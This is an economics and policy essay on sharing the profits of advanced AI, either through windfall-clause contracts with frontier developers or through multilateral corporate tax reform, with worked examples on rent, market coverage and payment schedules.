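# Sharing the profits of advanced AI by contract with a few developers or by multilateral tax reform

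## The problem and the two proposed remedies

Profit-sharing proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) would pass part of AI companies' earnings to people who own no shares in them. Only a few firms, called frontier developers, can train AI models that perform at or near the best available level. The proposals respond to a forecast that if these firms' systems come to do much of the world's paid work, income that employees in every country now earn would flow to the firms' owners. Under present rules, most other people and governments would receive little of it.

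One proposed remedy is a windfall agreement, a contract in which a developer commits to give others part of its future AI gains, in cash or shares. The other is multilateral tax reform, in which states agree on new rules for taxing multinational companies and dividing the revenue.

### Why present taxes could miss much of the money

Governments rely largely on taxes on work. In 2023, the average member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy forum of 38 mostly rich countries, got 23.7% of its revenue from personal income tax, 25.5% from social security contributions and 11.9% from corporate income tax (OECD, *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024*, 2025). Personal income tax also falls on dividends and rents, so the first figure somewhat overstates the role of wages. Still, when the OECD (2025) broke the revenue down for 29 countries, income from employment was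 the largest source in all of them, although its share had slipped in most since 2011.

Capital is taxed more lightly than labour. The OECD calculates that income tax and social contributions took 35.1% of the total cost of employing a single worker on the average wage in 2025. Its *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026), which covers a much wider set of countries, reports an average statutory corporate tax rate of 21.2%, down from 28.0% in 2000. The two rates also apply to different things, since a company pays tax only on what remains after it deducts its costs.

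Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* compares the tax raised when a person does a job with the tax raised when AI does it. This version of the comparison uses some invented numbers. An employee who costs a firm $100,000 generates roughly $35,000 in tax. Suppose an AI service does the same work for the same price, and the developer spends $60,000 of that on chips and electricity. The remaining $40,000 is profit, which yields about $8,500 in tax at a 21.2% rate. The government recovers part of the difference because the suppliers also pay taxes and shareholders owe tax on dividends and capital gains. But shareholders can often defer their taxes, sometimes indefinitely, and pay them at preferential rates.

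Capital also moves more easily than people do. A worker pays tax where she lives and works, but a multinational records its profit wherever it holds its patents and software, and it has some freedom to choose where that is. The OECD finds "suggestive evidence" that companies still report profits away from their real activity, though it cautions that high inflation in 2023 may have affected the data. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) applies the point to AI by assuming an economy in which income shifts from labour to capital and intellectual property that can be held abroad.

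Even a company that shifts no profits pays most of its tax in its home country, where it has its headquarters. Its market countries are those where it has customers, whether or not it has staff or offices there. Traditional rules tie corporate tax to headquarters and physical presence, so a search company could earn billions from advertisers in France and owe no corporate tax there if it had no significant presence in the country. According to Windfall Trust, Google pays over 80% of its corporate tax in the United States, which generates less than half of its revenue. Similarly, if a frontier developer had customers in every country but only a few thousand employees, most of any tax it paid would go to its home country.

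How much revenue is at stake depends on how far labour's share of income falls. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive a ceiling. Let α be the share of output that goes to capital, and let ε measure how strongly people cut their working hours when tax takes more of their pay. The most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is then

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

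The numerator is labour's share of output, which revenue from a labour tax cannot exceed. The denominator allows for the work that people stop doing as the rate rises. With ε at 0.5, the ceiling is half of output when capital receives a third of income, and about 18% when capital receives four fifths. It reaches zero when labour earns nothing. However, an economy with such machines would probably produce far more, so revenue from wages could rise even as it fell as a share of output.

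Whether growth of that kind would rescue public budgets depends on how governments adjust their spending. In the model of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), automation raises output and wages but lowers labour's share of income, and the deficit grows because labour is taxed at a higher rate than capital. Growth relieves this pressure if the government holds public services fixed in real terms, since the same services then cost a smaller share of a larger economy, but not if services grow in line with the economy.

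Some analysts reject the premise that labour income will decline. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (Long, 2026) advises policymakers not to change the tax base on that assumption. This advice is a stronger argument against an immediate overhaul of the tax system than against a promise that takes effect only if extreme profits appear, because such a promise costs almost nothing if the forecast is wrong. The international problem also doesn't depend on the labour share. Even if wages held up everywhere, a few dominant firms would still pay tax on their profits mainly in their home countries.

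### Windfall profits and economic rent

Windfall profits are extremely high yearly profits, counted before income tax. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020), the report that gave the contract route its present form, uses an indicative threshold of 1% of gross world product (GWP), the total yearly economic output of all countries. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of GWP, so the threshold is about 17 times that share. O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that had reached it.

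Economists who write about taxing such profits use a different concept, economic rent, which is profit beyond what was needed to attract the capital and effort that produced it. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a data centre that earns $4 billion a year, and investors would have funded it for a 10% return, or $1 billion a year. The first $1 billion is the normal return and the other $3 billion is rent. A 50% tax on the rent takes $1.5 billion and leaves the investors with $2.5 billion, far more than they required, so they would still fund the centre. If the centre earned only the normal return, a 50% tax on that return would leave them with half of what they required, and they would put their money elsewhere. Korinek and Lockwood therefore hold that taxing rent causes no loss of efficiency, while taxing normal returns discourages investment.

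Rent is hard to tell from a reward for risk. If only one such data centre in four earns anything above its costs, investors need $4 billion a year from the successful one to average $1 billion, so what looks like rent is a reward for risk. AI development is this sort of gamble, and someone who looks only at the winner's accounts will overestimate how much a government or a contract can take without affecting the next investment. Korinek and Lockwood therefore separate rents that investors could expect in advance from high returns that only look like rent afterwards.

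Rent and windfall profits need not go to the same firms. A small company with one valuable patent may earn rent but never make profits near 1% of GWP, while a giant company could in principle pass that threshold with ordinary returns on an enormous stock of machines. Proposals for sharing AI profits mostly assume that a firm earning a windfall would also earn a great deal of rent, which is plausible if a few firms dominate the market.

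### From Bostrom's principle to the Windfall Clause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the contract idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He proposed a moral norm, the common good principle, under which machines that far exceed human intellect should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He meant the principle to be compatible with commerce, and suggested that a firm could satisfy it by adopting a "windfall clause". Shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and any profits above that would go to all of humanity, divided evenly or by some other universal moral criterion.

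Bostrom thought that adopting the clause would cost a firm almost nothing, because each firm was extremely unlikely to reach the ceiling and managers ordinarily ignore such remote possibilities. But if every serious contender signed, the public would have a valuable guarantee, at least to the extent that it could trust the firms to honor it. He suggested that states might make a similar agreement to share the excess if one country's output ever passed, say, 90% of the world's. In this first version of the proposal, he expected the principle to begin as a voluntary commitment and later be written into law and treaties.

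Researchers at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute turned this passage into a policy proposal, first in a short paper, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), and then in a longer 2020 report of the same name. Under the Windfall Clause, a firm makes a binding commitment, before any firm has a serious prospect of windfall profits, to give away part of any it earns. The firm is called the signatory, and the other party to the contract, the distributor, receives the payments and passes them on. The Oxford team replaced Bostrom's fixed dollar ceiling with an obligation that is tied to the size of the world economy and rises in steps, under a schedule called the windfall function.

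Besides addressing lost tax revenue, O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to cushion people who lose their jobs to automation through no fault of their own. They also feared that AI would concentrate wealth, and with it political power, because the industry has features of a natural oligopoly: high fixed costs, low costs for each additional customer, and systems that apply what they learn in one field to others. They added that automation might stop poorer countries from developing through cheap labour. They argued that a nontrivial probability of mass unemployment was enough to justify the proposal, because developers would owe large sums only if the windfall arrived.

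A version of the idea has since moved from philosophy into corporate politics. In July 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. The plan was meant to benefit one country, rather than all of humanity as Bostrom and the Oxford team had intended.

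### The opening case for contracts over taxes

The obvious alternative is to tax the windfall, which the 2020 report discusses as an objection to its own proposal. A country that raises its corporate tax alone gives firms a reason to report their profits elsewhere, so reformers want states to act together. In a multilateral reform, governments agree on who may tax a multinational's profit and on a minimum rate. The main forum is the Inclusive Framework, a group of about 147 countries and jurisdictions that negotiates corporate tax rules through the OECD and the G20 group of large economies. Its Pillar One plan would let market countries, where firms have their customers, tax part of the largest firms' profits, and Pillar Two would set a minimum rate.

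In the 2019 paper, however, O'Keefe and his Oxford colleagues called the Clause "more presently actionable" because a contract needs the consent of individual firms, whereas a large tax reform needs political majorities. They also expected firms to accept the Clause more willingly than a tax, since pledging a donation can earn a company goodwill from customers, staff and governments that obeying tax law would not.

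Another reason to bind a firm by contract in advance is that once it has its windfall, it can spend part of the money lobbying against a tax. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with their warning to firms that public anger over unshared profits could bring hostile legislation. Both could happen, and they do not claim to know which side would win, but they suggest that an early agreement might avoid the conflict.

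Their main argument is that a national tax mainly benefits the taxing nation's citizens, who are likely to be rich already, while a distributor can pay people in any country and choose the uses that do the most good per dollar. This is a strong argument against relying on the home country to tax the profits. It is weaker against a multilateral tax, which could also give revenue to the countries where AI services are sold, though a country whose people buy few of them would gain little from a rule based on sales.

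O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that measures from democratic institutions are often more legitimate than private ones, and that compliance with a tax might be higher because states have powers that no charity has. In the 2019 paper, they even wrote that taxation "might be overall preferable". They never offered the Clause as a substitute for taxation. A private contract cannot override a tax, and they would welcome taxes that served the same ends.

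Much of the case for contracts therefore rests on how few firms are in a position to earn a windfall. Persuading five boards of directors sounds easier than persuading 147 governments, but a contract binds only the firms that sign it, whereas a tax, once enacted, also binds those that object. If one important firm refused to sign, most of the money could fall outside the agreement. Enforcing a contract may be even harder than getting it signed. As O'Keefe and colleagues observe, a firm that owed money under the Clause would by definition be among the most powerful agents in the world, able to hunt for loopholes, outspend its opponents in court or put pressure on lawmakers and judges. The choice between the two routes thus depends on whether having few firms makes contracts easier to get and to enforce.

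## Working out which firms would have to sign

The case for contracts assumes that only a few firms will be able to train the best models, and that those firms will keep the profit from AI instead of losing it to suppliers, customers or rivals. An agreement among developers can raise a lot of money only if both are true. There is fairly good evidence for the first assumption and much less for the second.

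### The developers now at the frontier

There is no official list of frontier developers, but model rankings give a rough one. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports the scores that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the leading models on 23 October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, from the US company Anthropic, led with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI in Beijing, had 55. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a second Anthropic model had 53 each. These five models came from four developers, three of them American and one Chinese.

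A looser standard would add two American firms, Amazon and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. It would also add the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Z AI and MiniMax, which release models close behind the best, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* by yaroslavvb. That would raise the total from four firms to about nine. Anyone drafting an agreement would need to decide how close to the best a model has to be, since a firm that trails by a few months today could lead next year.

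Of the American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI give the clearest view of what AI models earn, because Google and Amazon combine AI with much larger businesses. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

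OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts the loss at $13.5 billion, which includes the costs that the adjusted figure leaves out. The two firms' revenues are not quite comparable because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

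A firm's market share depends heavily on which market is measured. Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that two companies took 70% of what businesses spent on AI coding tools, or about $24 billion. Menlo Ventures (2026), an investor in Anthropic, puts all business spending on deploying AI at $177 billion in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*. The two estimates may not cover the same things, but if they are roughly comparable, the two companies' $24 billion from coding tools is only 13% of the wider market.

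Even a large market share would not prove that a firm earns rent. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, since a firm may have won more customers by being more efficient.

### What could make the developers fewer or more numerous

In *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) analyse the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They find significant economies of scale, because training is a fixed cost. If a model costs $10 billion to train, a firm with 10 million customers has to recover $1,000 from each, but a firm with 100 million has to recover only $100. They also find economies of scope, since the same chips, data and researchers can serve many products. One of their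 concerns is market tipping, in which a firm's lead helps it gain a larger lead until it has most of the market.

Scarce computing power also makes it hard for newcomers to compete. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Larger rivals reserve capacity years ahead, and few newcomers could raise the sums they spend. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year.

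Price competition, however, can eliminate rent even in a highly concentrated market. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, a wiki summary of the paper, lists "Bertrand-like pricing" and an entrant that reached the top after 17 months among the paper's evidence. In Bertrand's model, firms that sell the same product undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. Two firms are enough for this to happen. But firms that price this way cannot recover their training costs. If the weaker ones ran out of money and left, the survivors could raise prices again, and the price war could eventually lead to a monopoly.

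Pressure on prices looks moderate so far. Anthropic told investors that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is around 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue, which still rose by more than $5 billion. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, so prices could fall further.

Customers also move between developers. OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter, helped by new models and what Dina calls aggressive price cuts. Then buyers disliked its next model, GPT-6.2. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a report that annualised revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, the same as two months before and about 20% below the company's target. The Chinese business site Huxiu, in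 *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), puts GPT-6.2's share of spending by software developers at 5.9%, against 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same point after its launch. Meanwhile, Google's new Neon model was gaining users.

A small group of buyers could shift a lot of revenue. Kharazian (2026), who tracks business spending for the payments company Ramp, finds in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

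O'Keefe and colleagues give another reason the list of signatories might not be short. If skills transfer poorly from one field to another, AI might produce many monopolies, each in its own industry. The rents would still be large, but many firms would have to sign.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. Other companies can then sell access to the model without paying to train it, which limits what the developers of closed models can charge for similar work.

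*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until the next open release, and Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. Raschka adds that the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true gap is wider.

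Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. But the gap could be larger in practice. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how models perform on new work.

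Closed models can earn rent even though open models trail them by only a few months. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that closed models can handle has been doubling every 5.5 months, so a lead of 4.4 months lets them handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.7, times as long. Mozilla finds that either kind of model is adequate for work that takes a person less than eight hours. A closed developer therefore earns its premium on longer tasks, and keeps it only by releasing better models.

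The same lag would be worth more if progress sped up. If the doubling time fell to two months while open models stayed 4.4 months behind, closed models would handle tasks about 4.6 times as long as open models could, and their developers could charge more for the difference. A lag of a few months is therefore weak evidence against a future windfall, although it helps explain why developers earn so little now.

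### Where the profit goes

Developers are only one part of the industry, which *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) divides into layers including capital, hardware, data, models and infrastructure such as data centres. Rent tends to collect in the layer where buyers have the fewest alternatives, which is currently hardware. The results that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, published in November 2026 are far better than those of its customers.

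| Company | Quarter ended | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion profit |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss |
| OpenAI | 30 September 2026 | $10.0 billion | $13.5 billion loss |

Nvidia's operating profit was almost three times the two developers' combined revenue, and its net income was $65.3 billion. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so making its products cost about a quarter of what customers paid.

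The firms earning these profits may not be the ones that end up with the rents from AI. Much of the money comes from firms building data centres ahead of demand, and developers pay for computing partly with their investors' money. Chip orders will fall if AI revenue disappoints, but if it grows as investors hope, developers may start to earn a return on the computing that now makes them unprofitable. Some of Nvidia's profit is also a reward for earlier risks. Still, a contract that bound only developers would collect nothing from the most profitable firm in the table.

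Cloud providers, which own data centres and lease out computing power, may also collect some of the rents. The largest of them and similar operators bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in Nvidia's third fiscal quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Anthropic attributed its operating loss mainly to computing power bought at short notice, which costs it significantly more than capacity under long contracts. In a shortage, companies with spare machines receive that extra money.

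Some companies, including Google and Amazon, train models, design chips and run cloud services. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's paper, warns that AI developers will have growing incentives to merge with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products. An agreement should therefore bind the parent company. If only Google's AI laboratory signed, the group could earn its rents in the cloud business, which the contract would not cover.

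The rents might also go to the firms that use AI. In the previous section's example, a developer charged $100,000 for an AI service that cost $60,000 to run and replaced an employee who cost the same $100,000. If a rival offered an equally good service for $61,000, the developer would have to match it, and its profit would fall from $40,000 to $1,000. The customer would save the other $39,000. A customer with little competition, such as a dominant insurer, could keep that saving as profit. If the customer instead had competitors that bought the same service, they would cut their prices to win business, and the saving would pass to consumers.

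O'Keefe and colleagues partly anticipated this by defining a "firm" as a company that builds or uses AI systems capable of generating windfall profits. But if the gains go to consumers through lower prices, nobody earns a rent to share by contract. Many more people then benefit, though mostly those who can afford the products.

### A coverage test

A buyer of insurance asks which losses a policy covers, and one can ask much the same of a windfall agreement: what share of expected AI rents would its signatories earn? The answer has to allow for several possible futures. For each future, let p be its probability, T the total rent that all firms would earn and S the part that signatories would earn. With three futures, coverage is

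(p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + p₃S₃) / (p₁T₁ + p₂T₂ + p₃T₃).

All the shares in the table below are assumptions. Gains to consumers are left out, because they are not rents.

| Assumed share of AI rents | One dominant developer | Four rival developers | Cheap models, rents in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest developer | 60% | 10% | 2% |
| Other developers | 5% | 30% | 3% |
| Chipmakers | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Cloud providers | 10% | 15% | 20% |
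| Firms that use AI | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| **Coverage if all developers sign** | **65%** | **40%** | **5%** |
| **Coverage if the largest developer refuses** | **5%** | **30%** | **3%** |
| **Coverage if all developers and chipmakers sign** | **80%** | **70%** | **65%** |

With one dominant developer, the agreement depends almost entirely on that firm's signature, which also gives it a strong bargaining position. With four equal rivals, one refusal removes only a quarter of the developers' share of the rents, but even full participation covers less than half of all rents. In the third case, the number of developers that sign hardly matters, because an agreement without the chipmakers would miss nearly all the rents.

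To combine the cases, suppose their probabilities are 20%, 40% and 40%, and total rents are $2 trillion, $1 trillion and $0.5 trillion a year. Expected rents are then $1 trillion a year, of which developers earn $430 billion, so an agreement with all developers has 43% coverage. Averaging the three coverage figures by probability alone would give 31%. The formula gives a higher result because it also weights each case by its rents, which are largest in the case with a dominant developer. For the same reason, coverage drops to about 15% if the largest developer refuses in every case. If all developers sign, adding the chipmakers raises coverage from 43% to 73%.

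This last figure is a reason to ask Nvidia to sign, even though it would owe little under the Clause at its present profits. It is also a reason to let firms join later, or to have the agreement cover every company in a signatory's group, since nobody knows which layer will prove most profitable. Coverage is only an upper limit on what an agreement can share, because a signatory's rents may be too low to trigger a payment, particularly where four firms divide the total.

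### The gap left by Chinese developers

An agreement among American firms would leave out some of the closest competitors. If one of the four rivals in the table were Chinese and did not sign, coverage would fall from 40% to 30%. If the single dominant developer were Chinese, it would fall from 65% to 5%. This gap is worth reporting separately from ordinary refusals because it has a different remedy. An American holdout might respond to pressure from its customers, its staff or the US government, whereas a Chinese developer would probably need the Chinese government at least not to object before it promised a large part of its profits to a foreign distributor.

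For now, the Chinese firms affect the agreement more by lowering prices than by earning rents of their own. Moonshot gives away the weights of its best models, so other companies can host them and keep the proceeds. Krywko suggests this makes practical sense for a company short of computing power, since it spreads the model far beyond Moonshot's own machines. But it also lowers the prices the American developers can charge, and therefore the profit they would share.

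That pressure could ease if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the closed frontier, and the best American one is about six months behind. The lag would then grow to about six months, and both Chinese developers and the developers of closed frontier models could charge more. Chinese developers would earn a larger share of the world's AI rents, so their absence from the agreement would matter more.

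Signing Nvidia would do little to fill the gap. The company's forecast for the current quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing products in China, so any rents on the chips that Chinese developers buy at home would go to other suppliers. China belongs to the Inclusive Framework, so a multilateral tax could in principle reach these firms, but only if Beijing agreed to apply it.

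## Setting what a signatory owes

An agreement could cover most AI rents and still raise little money if its signatories owe only a small part of their profits. O'Keefe and colleagues listed six criteria that a payment schedule should meet and gave a sample windfall function to show that meeting them is feasible, but they did not propose a final schedule.

### The sample windfall function

The function works like income tax brackets. A signatory adds up its profits for the year, including those of its subsidiaries, and pays a higher rate on each successive slice. The dollar figures below assume a GWP of $128 trillion, the International Monetary Fund's October forecast for 2026 as reported in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026).

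| Yearly profit as a share of GWP | In dollars | Rate on the profit in this bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $128 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.8 trillion | 50% |

A firm whose profits equal 2% of GWP pays nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% on the next 0.9% and 20% on the last 1%. As a percentage of GWP, it owes

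(0 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 1) = 0.209.

That is about 10% of its profits, or $268 billion at the current GWP, and almost all of it comes from the 20% bracket. A firm with profits equal to 1% of GWP would owe less than 1% of those profits, while a firm with profits equal to 10% of GWP would owe about 18%.

O'Keefe and colleagues based the 1% rate on what a typical Fortune 500 company gives to charity. The 20% rate is slightly below the US corporate tax rate of 21%, so a firm with a windfall would in effect pay a second corporate tax. Because the Clause counts profit before income tax, the firm owes both the tax and the Clause payment in full, which together could take 41 cents of each extra dollar in the 20% bracket. The firm would keep a little more if it could deduct its Clause payments, as US law allows for charitable gifts of up to 10% of taxable income.

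The function uses published accounts and GWP to meet two of the six criteria, transparency and scale-sensitivity. Outsiders should be able to check what a firm owes, and a sum that looks like a windfall today might be unremarkable in a much larger economy. But the contract has to say which measure of GWP it uses. In April, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) put world output for 2026 at $126 trillion at market exchange rates and $223 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Using the second figure would raise the 1% threshold from $1.26 trillion to $2.23 trillion.

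Adequacy and competitiveness conflict, because the payments should be large enough to make a real difference to the problems that AI causes, but small enough that the signatory can still invest and compete with firms that haven't signed. In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume GWP will be $268 trillion. It would owe $488 billion, more than Americans gave to charity in 2018. But payments on this scale would provide only a small universal income. A firm earning 2% of GWP today would owe $268 billion, or about $33 for each person in the world.

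The criterion of incentive alignment says that a signatory should always be better off earning more. Brackets achieve this because each rate applies only to the profit within its own bracket. If a firm instead owed 20% of all its profits once they passed 1% of GWP, crossing that threshold by a dollar would cost it about $244 billion, so it would have a strong incentive to keep its profits just below the threshold.

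The last criterion, pre-windfall commitment, explains the 1% bracket. Small early payments would let the firm and the distributor practise while little was at stake. If the firm later denied that it had meant to be bound, the payments would also be evidence in court that it had.

### What Nvidia would owe now

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues knew of only one existing company, Saudi Aramco, that had passed the first threshold. Its 2018 profits of $111 billion were 0.129% of GWP, so it would have owed about $250 million.

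Nvidia has since passed it too. *Income Taxes*, a note in the company's annual accounts, gives pre-tax profits of $33.8 billion, $84.0 billion and $141.5 billion for the three fiscal years to January 2026. The last was about 0.12% of GWP, and Nvidia would have owed roughly $230 million on it under the Clause.

Nvidia would owe more at its current rate of profit. Its operating profit of $77.5 billion in the quarter to October is equivalent to $310 billion a year, or 0.24% of GWP. Under the function, it would owe 1% of the $182 billion above the threshold, or $1.8 billion. The company expects an income tax rate of 16% to 18% this year, so its income tax on the same profit would be around $50 billion.

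The Clause covers all income before tax, including gains on investments, so operating profit is not quite the right measure. Nvidia (2026) reported pre-tax income of $141.4 billion for the six months to July, of which $23.7 billion was gains on shares it held in other companies. Doubling the half-year figure gives a payment of $1.5 billion with those gains and $1.1 billion without them. A contract should specify whether a signatory owes money on gains on shares it has not sold.

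Nvidia's rapid growth is a problem for the idea of a practice period. O'Keefe and colleagues thought it unlikely that a firm's profits would jump quickly from the 0% bracket to the 20% bracket. The bracket between them spans a tenfold increase in profits, and Nvidia's profits have grown about ninefold since the fiscal year that ended in January 2024. A firm growing at this pace would make small payments for only about three years before owing large ones. Nvidia would have to roughly quadruple its current profits to reach the 20% bracket.

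### Four firms instead of one

The sample function raises far less when the profits are divided among several firms. If four signatories each earn 0.5% of GWP, each owes 1% of the 0.4% of GWP it earns above the first threshold. Their payments total 0.016% of GWP, or about $20 billion, which is one thirteenth of what a single firm would owe on the same total profits.

Most of this drop comes from the first split. Two firms with profits of 1% of GWP each would owe 0.018% of GWP in total, hardly more than the four firms would, because neither has any profit in the 20% bracket. The table compares the sample function with two possible remedies, with total profits at 2% of GWP in every row.

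| How the firms divide the profits | Sample function | All thresholds divided by four | Threshold on combined profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm at 2% | 0.209% | 0.352% | 0.209% |
| Two firms at 1% | 0.018% | 0.305% | 0.209% |
| Four firms at 0.5% | 0.016% | 0.209% | 0.209% |
| One firm at 1.4%, three at 0.2% | 0.092% | 0.238% | 0.209% |

The difference between what one firm and four firms would owe is partly defensible, because four smaller firms concentrate less power than one enormous firm. But workers who lose their jobs to AI need the same help however many firms are responsible.

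The difference also gives owners a reason to break a signatory into separate companies, a more drastic version of shifting profits to affiliates. A firm could also owe less by spreading its reported profit across years. If it earned 2% of GWP in one year and nothing in the next, it would owe 0.209% of GWP, but if it could report 1% in each year, it would owe a total of 0.018%. Charging firms on their average profit over several years would remove most of this benefit.

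Lower brackets are the simplest remedy. If the drafters divided every threshold by four, the 20% rate would start at 0.25% of GWP, and four equal firms would together owe exactly what one firm owes under the sample function. But 0.25% of GWP is only $320 billion, slightly more than Nvidia's annualised profit, so payment would no longer be a remote possibility and a board could not accept the commitment at little cost. The change would also raise what a single dominant firm owes from 10% of its profits to nearly 18%.

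Applying the threshold to combined profits avoids this. The distributor would add up the signatories' profits, apply the sample function to the total and divide the bill in proportion to each firm's profit. Four equal firms would then together owe 0.209% of GWP, about 10.5% of their profits.

But each firm's bill would then depend partly on its rivals' success. If one of the four earned an extra dollar, its own bill would rise by about 13 cents, and the other three bills would rise by about 2.4 cents each. A firm with modest profits could owe a tenth of them because a competitor had done well, although the agreement could exempt firms with profits below 0.1% of GWP.

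Signatories would also have a reason to keep others out, because a new signatory could raise the rate for all of them. If three firms each earn profits of 0.5% of GWP, the rate is 7.3% of profits, and a fourth firm of that size would raise it to 10.5%. The distributor could remove this incentive by basing the rate on the profits of all large AI firms, including those that hadn't signed. Signatories would then pay the higher rate from the start, while their unsigned rivals paid nothing.

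Charging a flat percentage is also a way to make the number of firms irrelevant, and a much simpler one. A tenth of the profits of four firms is the same as a tenth of the profits of one firm that earns as much as all four, and the same is true of a tenth of their shares.

### Cash or shares

The choice between cash and shares matters most to people who invest after a firm has signed. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that these investors would prefer a rival that has not signed, since it could offer a higher return.

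Suppose a signatory needs $10 billion for a data centre that would earn $1.2 billion a year, ignoring ordinary taxes, and investors require a 10% return, or $1 billion a year. If the firm owes 20% of its profits in cash, only $0.96 billion is left for investors, so nobody funds the centre. If the firm had instead given the distributor a fifth of its shares when it signed, it could sell $10 billion of new shares, and their buyers would receive the $1 billion a year they require. The remaining $0.2 billion would go to the earlier shareholders, including the distributor, so everyone would gain and the firm would build the centre. The distributor would then own a smaller percentage of a more valuable company.

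O'Keefe and colleagues see the same advantage in a Sovereign Automation Fund, a proposed public-interest body that would buy AI shares from the outset, because its stake would not distort the returns of later investors. However, early obligations cost more than remote ones, so a firm would probably agree to give away far less than a fifth of its shares.

A former equity analyst who writes online as Larks doubts that paying in shares helps at all. In the discussion under *FHI Report*, the post that announced the Windfall Clause, Larks points out that a firm owing $1 billion in cash could raise it by selling stock, and a firm owing $1 billion in stock could buy back $1 billion of its own shares, so the two debts are equivalent. The argument holds for a debt that comes due every year and grows with profits, but not for a stake that the firm grants once, because the firm then owes nothing more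 when it makes a new investment.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that a signatory could issue new preferred shares whose claim on the windfall came before the distributor's. Larks replied that priority mainly matters in bankruptcy, when the firm would have no windfall to share. Investors care instead about how much of the gain they keep if the firm succeeds.

The Clause could instead exempt new shares entirely. If a firm with 80 shares signed and then issued 10 more, the top rate of 50% would fall to 50% × 80/90, or 44.4%. Larks agrees that this would attract capital, but it would also be easy to abuse. A start-up could issue exempt shares to investors and staff until the original shares made up 1% of the total, and then buy back the original shares.

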